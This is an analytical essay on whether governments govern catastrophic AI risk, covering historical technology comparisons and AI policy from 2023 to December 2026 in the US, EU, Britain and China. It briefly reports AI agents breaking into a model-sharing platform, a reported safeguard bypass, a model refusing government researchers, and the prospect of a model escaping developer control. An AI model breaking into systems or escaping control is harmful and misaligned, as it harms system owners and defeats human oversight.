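A lack of rivalry cannot fully explain neglect, because governments also neglect some dangers that would be cheap to reduce. The law professor Jonathan Wiener proposes another cause in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The paper starts from the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until together they ruin it. Societies can overcome such problems by learning from experience, according to a summary of a lecture by Wiener, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from the Cambridge research center CSER. Fishing villages, for instance, can learn from a few bad seasons to set limits. But societies cannot learn this way from a catastrophe so rare that nobody remembers one, or so large that nobody gets a second try. Wiener names three reasons why people neglect these risks.

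One reason people may underestimate a risk that has never materialized is that they have no example to recall. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall it. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a demonstration in which most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

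Another reason, which Wiener calls mass numbing, is that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) applies the same idea to human extinction and quotes a writer named Walsh, who thinks people trust emotional memories more than "hard numbers".

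The last reason is that penalties deter less when the harm exceeds what anyone can pay, or when nobody is left to impose them. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If the accident would do $5 billion of damage, the company would pay $50 million on average, which matches the average harm. If it would do $5 trillion of damage, the average harm rises to $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so it would pay $500 million on average. The harm is a thousand times larger, but the deterrent is only ten times stronger. Similarly, voters cannot remove politicians from office after a disaster that kills everyone.

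Some of the evidence seems to contradict Wiener. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky cites, people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. The economist Kuran and the law professor Sunstein describe how public alarm about a risk can feed on itself until voters demand rules that the risk doesn't justify, and they want to protect civil servants from that pressure. These findings are compatible with Wiener's if people's attention depends on memorable examples rather than on the size of the risk. People would then exaggerate the rare dangers they hear about and ignore those they don't. In that case, a small AI accident with sympathetic victims could produce a law sooner than an expert forecast of catastrophe would.

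A stronger reply is that the psychological research mostly concerns individuals, while states can employ people to think about unlikely events. Wiener himself expects experts to worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar risks. A government can act on a catastrophe nobody has experienced. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, although none that large had struck in recorded history. But the search was cheap, and people had an example in mind because astronomers had watched a comet crash into Jupiter four years earlier.

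AI only partly fits Wiener's account, because the American public is already uneasy about it without having seen an AI catastrophe. But a government could address people's everyday worries about AI without addressing the rarest dangers.

Wiener concludes that the best reason to take precautions early is that people cannot learn from such disasters, not that the risks are uncertain. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a government that learned to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

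### How control shifts as a technology matures

A state's attention and its ability to act on it also change over time. Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), models how the state, firms and researchers compete and cooperate over a *strategic general purpose technology*, which has many uses and could create great wealth and affect national security. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms mainly want profit, and researchers value the freedom to share their work across borders.

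Leung divides a technology's life into three phases. In "emergence and promise", researchers make the basic discoveries, often with public money. In "commercialisation and proliferation", firms turn the research into products, and the state increasingly depends on those firms for the best technology. In "consolidation and contestation", the technology is mature, its effects are clear, and the state, firms and researchers fight over who may have it. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people and products to foreign adversaries.

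She tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In cryptography, she dated the first phase to the 1970s and the second to the 1980s. The long dispute over exports and keys came mostly in the third. She thought AI had been in its second phase since 2013. She therefore predicted that AI firms would face more laws and more pressure to serve national defense, and that researchers would lose political influence. She also predicted that the state would become more willing and able to control AI, partly through export controls. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models seven years later fits that last prediction well.

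All three cases are American, and Leung used them partly to refine the model, so their fit with it is limited evidence. A state can also want more control and fail to get it, as happened with encryption. And protection from danger is only one of the state's three goals in her model, so more control does not necessarily mean more safety.

The model also raises a problem of timing. If states gain control mainly after firms have built and sold a technology, they may be well placed to handle harm that builds up slowly, such as widespread job loss, but not a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

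### Eleven technologies side by side

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics. The last row of the table summarizes his judgment of the results.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
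| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | Failed | Worked for recombinant DNA, failed to prevent gene-edited babies |

Encryption is the clear failure of governance, and Vermeer attributes much of that failure to the lack of anything physical to control. That is plausible, but encryption is also the only one of the table's risky technologies that both had military uses and was easy for newcomers to make. Perhaps a state cannot control something that both armies and small companies want and can produce. Four cases are too few to decide between these explanations, but the choice hardly matters for AI, because both suggest that a state could control the training of frontier models but not the copying of published ones.

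Vermeer adds that governance depends on people agreeing about the danger. Everyone could picture a nuclear war after Hiroshima, but scenarios of AI catastrophe were much less detailed when he wrote in 2024. He therefore does not recommend a single model. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment, he would borrow from nuclear governance. If the risks are minimal, he would leave most governance to private bodies, as with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers shared norms like those geneticists developed, and he warns against repeating the controls on encryption.

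The next table adds the other technologies and shows how important people thought each one was at the time. The scores are rough, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Technology | Importance | Visible disaster | Rival state | Chokepoint | State funding from the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | High | Yes, many | No | No | No | Effective safety law after 36 years |
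| Radio (1917) | High in wartime | No | Yes | Yes, shore stations | Partly | State took it over, then gave most of it back |
| Leaded petrol | Moderate | Only among workers | No | Yes, few makers of the additive | No | National rule after 49 years |
| Civil aviation (1926) | Modest | Yes, crashes | No | No | Partly | Safety licensing that the industry wanted |
| Atomic bomb | Very high, if it worked | No | Yes | Yes, uranium plants | No, mostly foundations | State monopoly |
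| Recombinant DNA | High | No | No | Partly | Yes | Safety rules for funded research after 2 years |
| Encryption | High | No | Yes | No | Yes | State tried to restrict it and failed |
| Ozone-destroying gases | High | Yes, the ozone hole | No | Yes, few makers | No | Treaty 13 years after the first warning |
| Commercial internet | High | Minor | No | Partly | Yes | State left most of it to private firms |
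| Synthetic DNA orders | High | No | No | Yes, DNA makers | Partly | Partial safety rules after 22 years |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Incidents, but no mass deaths | Yes | Chips for training, none for published models | Only for early research | Undecided |

Disasters only partly explain when states step in. Steamboats exploded for decades before the government passed an effective law, yet it built the atomic bomb without a disaster to prompt it. Early state funding does not explain much either, since the government paid for encryption research and the early internet but ended up controlling neither.

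The presence of a rival state seems to matter, especially to what the government tried to do. With radio, the atomic bomb and encryption, it tried to take possession of the technology or keep it from others. It succeeded with radio and the bomb, which had chokepoints, and failed with encryption, which had none. In the other historical cases, it wrote safety rules, often late, or mostly left the technology alone.

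AI most resembles radio and the atomic bomb because it involves a rival state and, for training, a chokepoint. If the pattern holds, governments will get deeply involved in AI, but mainly to have it themselves and deny it to others. Safety rules might follow, as they did for nuclear power, but these cases give little reason to expect them to come first.

### What the comparison can prove

If having a rival made no difference to what the government wanted, the chance that the three possession cases would be exactly the three rival cases would be only 1 in 120. But that calculation is valid only if someone fixed the categories before looking at the cases, and nobody did. The table has five possible explanations and several ways to describe each outcome, so a reader who searches it will probably find some neat pattern by luck. Ten historical cases can also cover at most ten of the 32 possible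 combinations of five yes-or-no characteristics.

Hindsight affects the scores too. If we credit a technology with a chokepoint because the state managed to control it, then "states control technologies that have chokepoints" becomes true by definition. A fair test would have to score AI's chokepoints now, before anyone knows whether controls on chips have worked.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Leung picked the technologies that scored highest for wealth, security and range of use, and Vermeer picked ones that influential people were already proposing as models for AI. Those are sensible ways to find useful lessons, but they don't produce a representative sample. People also remember dramatic government projects better than quiet inaction. Suppose 100 technologies gave a country some advantage over a rival, and the state took control of 30 of them. If 80% of those 30 and 10% of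 the other 70 became famous, historians would know of 24 takeovers and 7 cases without one. They would conclude that states take control 77% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

The record can also mislead in the other direction, because people forget dangers that someone dealt with. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up, as Vermeer notes. Without the prediction, hardly anyone would credit states with helping to keep the number down. Private successes are even easier to miss, because a company that quietly abandons a dangerous product leaves no law or treaty for historians to find. The surviving record therefore probably makes risk reduction look more dependent on states than it is.

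AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, has looked for some of these missing cases by collecting technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but didn't. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace lists human cloning, genetic enhancement of people and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

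Genetic enhancement is the hardest of these cases to explain for anyone who thinks rivalry decides whether states step in. A country with healthier and cleverer citizens would gain a lasting advantage, so enhancement should score high on Ding and Dafoe's formula, yet no government is known to have a serious program. Scientists' norms and public disgust seem to explain much of this restraint, and agreements between states fairly little.

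These may not be cases of restraint. Some of the technologies may have been less useful or more difficult than they seemed, and a genetically enhanced generation would take twenty years to grow up, which is longer than most leaders stay in office. AI is much more tempting because it is already profitable and improves within months. AI Impacts also searched for examples of restraint, just as people who write about the Manhattan Project look for examples of control, so neither set of examples can show how common restraint or control is. But a single real case of restraint would be enough to show that rivals sometimes forgo a technology that would give them an advantage.

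## What have states done about AI so far?

Older cases are a biased sample because historians remember the Manhattan Project better than the technologies that governments ignored. The record on AI avoids some of this bias because it covers both action and inaction on a single technology. It is short, running from 2023, when leading scientists publicly named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, to early December 2026. If the stakes argument is right, we would expect governments to have done more about AI's risks as its importance became clearer. We would expect them to have mostly tried to acquire the technology and keep it from rivals if AI is following the pattern of radio and the atomic bomb.

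Governments have acted on AI mainly to gain an advantage over rivals, raise revenue, protect consumers from ordinary harm, and prevent catastrophe. A measure can have several of these aims, and officials don't always disclose them, so classifying measures by aim takes some judgment.

### American policy from 2023 to early 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (basic computer calculations) to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. Few if any models had used that much computing by then, so the rule applied mainly to future systems. Biden relied on a 1950 defense production law, so he did not need Congress to act. His administration also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

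Biden had issued the order without Congress, so his successor could revoke it the same way. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute remained, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name.

International meetings moved in the same direction. Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety in 2023, and its Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories, focused heavily on safety. MeriTalk reports that the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". At that summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).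 The American delegation also rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Meanwhile, the US government promoted AI. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 technology companies met officials in December 2025 to discuss the Genesis Mission, an order directing the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI. By June 2026, nearly three dozen countries had signed an American declaration that favors growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

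Congress has still not passed a law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In 2025 it did pass the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House approved the act 409 to 2, even though legislators disagree about the pace of AI. In March 2026 Trump proposed a framework for further legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophe.

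AI became more capable and valuable over these years, but federal action on its largest risks shrank. The change of president explains this much better than any change in the stakes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same administration intervened forcefully when an AI company resisted its demands. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. When negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" on March 3, 2026, which barred Claude from the department's supply chain, including its contractors' work. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

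Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about how AI should be used.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people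 could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under this law without intending harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. The company has challenged the ruling, so the dispute was not quite over in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm points out that a single government win was enough to create legal risks for contractors that rely on Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that officials could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

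In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The stated goal was an "AI-first fighting force", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

Hegseth's main aim was military advantage. The designation could be called a safety measure in the sense that soldiers need tools that work, but the Pentagon was worried about an AI model that refuses to act. People who fear catastrophe from AI mostly worry about models that act when they shouldn't, or that help anyone who asks.

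### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order that took its Fable and Mythos models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the models, and the company could comply only by disabling both for every customer. The order gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method, presumably a way around the models' safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

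The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes the contrast with the White House's stated commitment to deregulation. The models were still offline when the State Department published its list of countries that had agreed to favor growth over strict rules.

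The order's aim is harder to classify. If people could get around the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not bar Americans. Officials may have cared mostly about foreign adversaries, in which case the aim was mainly advantage. Or they may have wanted the models offline for everyone, mainly to prevent serious misuse, and used export law because it was the quickest tool they had.

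Trump's order of the same month, which asks developers to give the government early access to their models, also has mixed aims. Testing a model before release can reveal whether it helps people attack power grids, but it can also show the government how its own spies could use the model.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) has a clearer safety purpose than most federal measures. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the six companies that signed it agreed to outside audits. They also promised to create internal teams to track what their models can do, and to have an independent committee oversee those teams.

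CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, partly to keep them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance.

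These dates make the promises easier to check. A journalist can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the standards are internal, and the companies may hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can report whether a company follows its own rules, which is useful only if the rules are good.

The accord has no legal force, but Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The signers may take it more seriously than an ordinary promise because he could punish a company in other ways, as Anthropic's experience shows. When the companies signed, the White House was also considering making the accord binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

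### Jay Clayton's task force

On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael from the Pentagon.

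The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force's charter calls for dealing with threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks while preventing overregulation.

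Clayton has rejected a pause on more advanced models and thinks that consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, so they suit faulty products better than a disaster that no company could pay for. He also told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would help the United States deal with AI's other risks.

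His preferred precedent is aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. But the Air Commerce Act also required an official to license pilots and certify aircraft, and nobody in the federal government has an equivalent duty for AI models.

The December meeting on the accord is the force's main visible work on safety so far. On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own task force to support Clayton. This second task force will pursue foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can deter some criminals, but they cannot prosecute a model that escapes its developer's control.

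David Sacks, who was informally called the "AI czar" before Clayton, takes a different view of who should act. He supports a slowdown but wrote in September that technology leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". An official adviser can therefore take the danger seriously and still think companies should deal with it.

### Inquiries and proposals for public ownership

Investigating a company is a smaller step than regulating it, but an inquiry can lead to rules. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. A year later, an FTC official confirmed a wider inquiry into the leading AI laboratories, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Senate Banking Committee asked Jensen Huang, who resigned as head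 of Nvidia in November, mostly about chips reaching China.

No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, and even partial public ownership has not gone beyond discussion. Trump has said that the US government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The 5% stake that Altman suggested would give the government 5% of any dividends but little control, because other shareholders could easily outvote it.

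### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the binding rules on catastrophic risk come from individual states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold Biden had used, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

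Those larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

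New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to bring the two closer before she signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

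Illinois has also passed laws against more familiar harms. Since August 2025, it has banned companies from offering therapy conducted by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

The federal government has tried to stop much of this legislation. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of US states' AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order to centralize AI regulation in Washington, which could lead to legal battles with California, New York and Illinois, according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge US states'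 laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal those laws by itself, and California's act took effect three weeks later.

California's and New York's laws suggest that legislators will sometimes do more than protect consumers from everyday harms. But neither law requires a license, and a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it is unlikely to be penalized. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

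### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

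On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. No fine is known so far, but that is weak evidence about enforcement because the powers are four months old and EU investigations often take years.

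The EU has postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. These were due in August 2026, but most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The EU therefore delayed many of its rules against ordinary harm but kept its timetable for frontier models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if voters' everyday complaints always came first.

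Britain has expertise in testing AI models, but developers share them voluntarily. It founded its AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before companies release them. It cannot compel a developer to share a model. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law.

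### China's rules

China's government imposed binding rules on AI services sooner than most. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep their systems from producing content that threatens state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, which in practice works much like licensing. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

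The rules mainly aim to control what people read and say, an aim that does not fit any of the four categories. They also protect consumers from fraud and misuse of their data. But the 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public, so a developer could train a very dangerous model for internal use without breaking them. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

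A state can be heavily involved in AI and still leave much of the risk of catastrophe to others, as China does. But China's rules give officials staff and procedures they could later use to address that risk.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The AI talks then moved into the two countries' trade negotiations. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

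Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He expected to advance the dialogue when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19.

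Xi and Trump discussed AI at their meeting. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. It is unclear whether the channel works or whether the new dialogue between the two governments has met separately.

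The most concrete result was Bessent's statement afterward that Trump and Xi both wanted humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering the launch of any "major military operation". The second version would still allow an army to let a drone choose its own targets in a small skirmish. Neither version included a way to check whether the other side complies.

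Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The safety cooperation is voluntary for now, unlike the chip restrictions, which are legally binding. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

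### The measures by degree and aim

The table runs roughly from least to most state involvement. Where a measure has several aims, the one that seems strongest comes first.

| Measure | Kind of involvement | Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Senate inquiries | Gathering information | Ordinary harm, catastrophic risk, advantage | Under way |
| US-China incident channel | Sharing information | Catastrophic risk | Agreed, but unclear whether it works |
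| British AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing | Catastrophic risk | Active |
| American testing before release | Voluntary testing | Catastrophic risk, advantage | Active |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Catastrophic risk | First deadlines on December 31 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination | Advantage, catastrophic risk | Report due around February 1 |
| Pentagon's AI contracts | Buying | Advantage | Active |
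| Exclusion of Anthropic | Refusing to buy, and barring contractors | Advantage | One designation upheld, one struck down |
| Biden's reporting order | Binding rules | Catastrophic risk, ordinary harm | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Take It Down Act | Binding rules | Ordinary harm | In force |
| Illinois laws on therapy and employment | Binding rules | Ordinary harm | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding rules | Catastrophic risk | In force |
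| New York's RAISE Act | Binding rules | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Binding rules | Ordinary harm | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU duties for frontier models | Binding rules, with power to withdraw models | Catastrophic risk, ordinary harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Close to licensing | Political control, ordinary harm | In force |
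| Export controls on chips | Licensing | Advantage | Tightened in November |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Licensing | Catastrophic risk or advantage | Lifted in June |
| Public stakes in AI developers | Ownership | Revenue | Only discussed |

States' AI measures address catastrophic risk more often than a cynic would expect, but most of those that do are voluntary or mainly require companies to make plans and report on them. The main exception is the EU's power to withdraw models from the market, which the Commission has had for only a few months. The US federal government has the most direct power over the leading developers, and it has used that power most forcefully to supply its armed forces, restrict foreigners and slow China.

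So far, AI resembles radio and the atomic bomb in the way the historical comparison suggested, though not perfectly. California and the EU wrote safety rules before any AI disaster had killed large numbers of people, and neither did so mainly to beat a rival. A government may find it easier to concentrate on safety if it doesn't host a project to win the AI race, though this can't explain California, which hosts several of the leading developers.

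### Fast growth or neglect

At the start of 2023, no government had a binding rule or a testing body devoted to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Less than four years later, the EU and California have rules in force, New York's are about to take effect, and Britain and the United States test models before release. The two main rivals also discuss these risks at presidential level. If the danger became public in 2023, the first national rule with legal force came within months, compared with 22 years for steamboats and 49 for leaded petrol. Even a US administration that dislikes regulation has withdrawn two models from the market, which Biden's never did.

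Someone could also read these facts as neglect. Biden's rule lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress has not replaced it. Companies set their own standards under the accord. California's penalties are trivial for the firms they apply to, and Europe's powers are untested. Starting the count in 2023 is also generous to states, since Yudkowsky and others had been warning about AI for well over a decade by then.

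The order of events suggests that, as with the atomic bomb, a specific and believable danger moved officials more than the general importance of the technology. American action on catastrophic risk fell in 2025 under a new president, although AI was becoming more important. It rose again in June 2026, by which time officials had come to see particular models as a threat to national security. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have started the change. The accord, Clayton's task force and the agreement on an incident channel came after the summer's incidents. Three years are too few to be sure, especially when so much depended on one election.

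Both readings can be true, because one concerns how fast governments' efforts are growing and the other how much of the job remains. Suppose that efforts double every year while the amount of work needed triples. After three years, governments are doing eight times as much, but the work has grown 27-fold. If they began by doing half of what was needed, they are now doing about 15%, despite the rapid growth in their efforts.

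Nobody has measured either rate well for AI, but some evidence will arrive soon. By February 2027, the signers of the accord should have auditors and written standards, and Clayton's force should have reported. If the force recommends compulsory testing of frontier models and Congress takes it up, the case for growth will look much stronger. If it recommends another round of promises, federal policy on catastrophic risk will be less legally binding than it was in October 2023, even though the models will be far more capable.

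## When states get involved, do they reduce the risk?

If Congress required tests of frontier models, the state would have acted on AI, but the risk might not fall. That would depend on who ran the tests, what they did about bad results, and what else the government wanted from the models. A government that wants AI for its army or economy has a reason to keep the tests short.

### Why higher stakes can make a state hurry

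Suppose a government can start using a powerful AI system now or spend six months testing it first. Testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%, but it would add ten percentage points to the chance that a rival gets ahead. Officials put the harm of a catastrophe at 1,000 units and the value of staying ahead at 100. On average, testing prevents 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm and loses 0.10 × 100 = 10 units of value, so they test.

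If AI turns out to be twice as important in every respect, the loss from testing and the harm it prevents both double, so the officials still test. But if only the value of the lead rises, from 100 to 300, testing loses them 30 units and prevents 20 units of harm, so they skip it. They also skip it at the original values if they count only the quarter of the harm that would fall on their own citizens, because testing then prevents 5 units of harm and loses them 10.

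Whether a state acts to reduce the risk depends on how the harm its officials fear compares with the benefits they expect, so greater expected benefits can make a state both more involved and less careful. Anyone who concludes from AI's importance that states will govern its risks is assuming that officials' fear will grow as fast as their ambition. Some officials, including Jay Clayton, even think that being first in AI will help their country deal with the danger, so they see moving quickly as a precaution.

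### A regulator that also promoted the industry

After Congress ended the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) judges that one agency could not do all three properly.

In the 1950s, the US government urged cautious electric companies to develop nuclear power faster. The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity early in the decade, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned in 1953 that energy-starved countries would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Electric companies were less eager because reactors would cost more to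 run than coal plants and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. The AEC therefore offered them free research and waived charges for the use of its fuel for seven years, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public insurance per reactor.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety experts reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on August 8.

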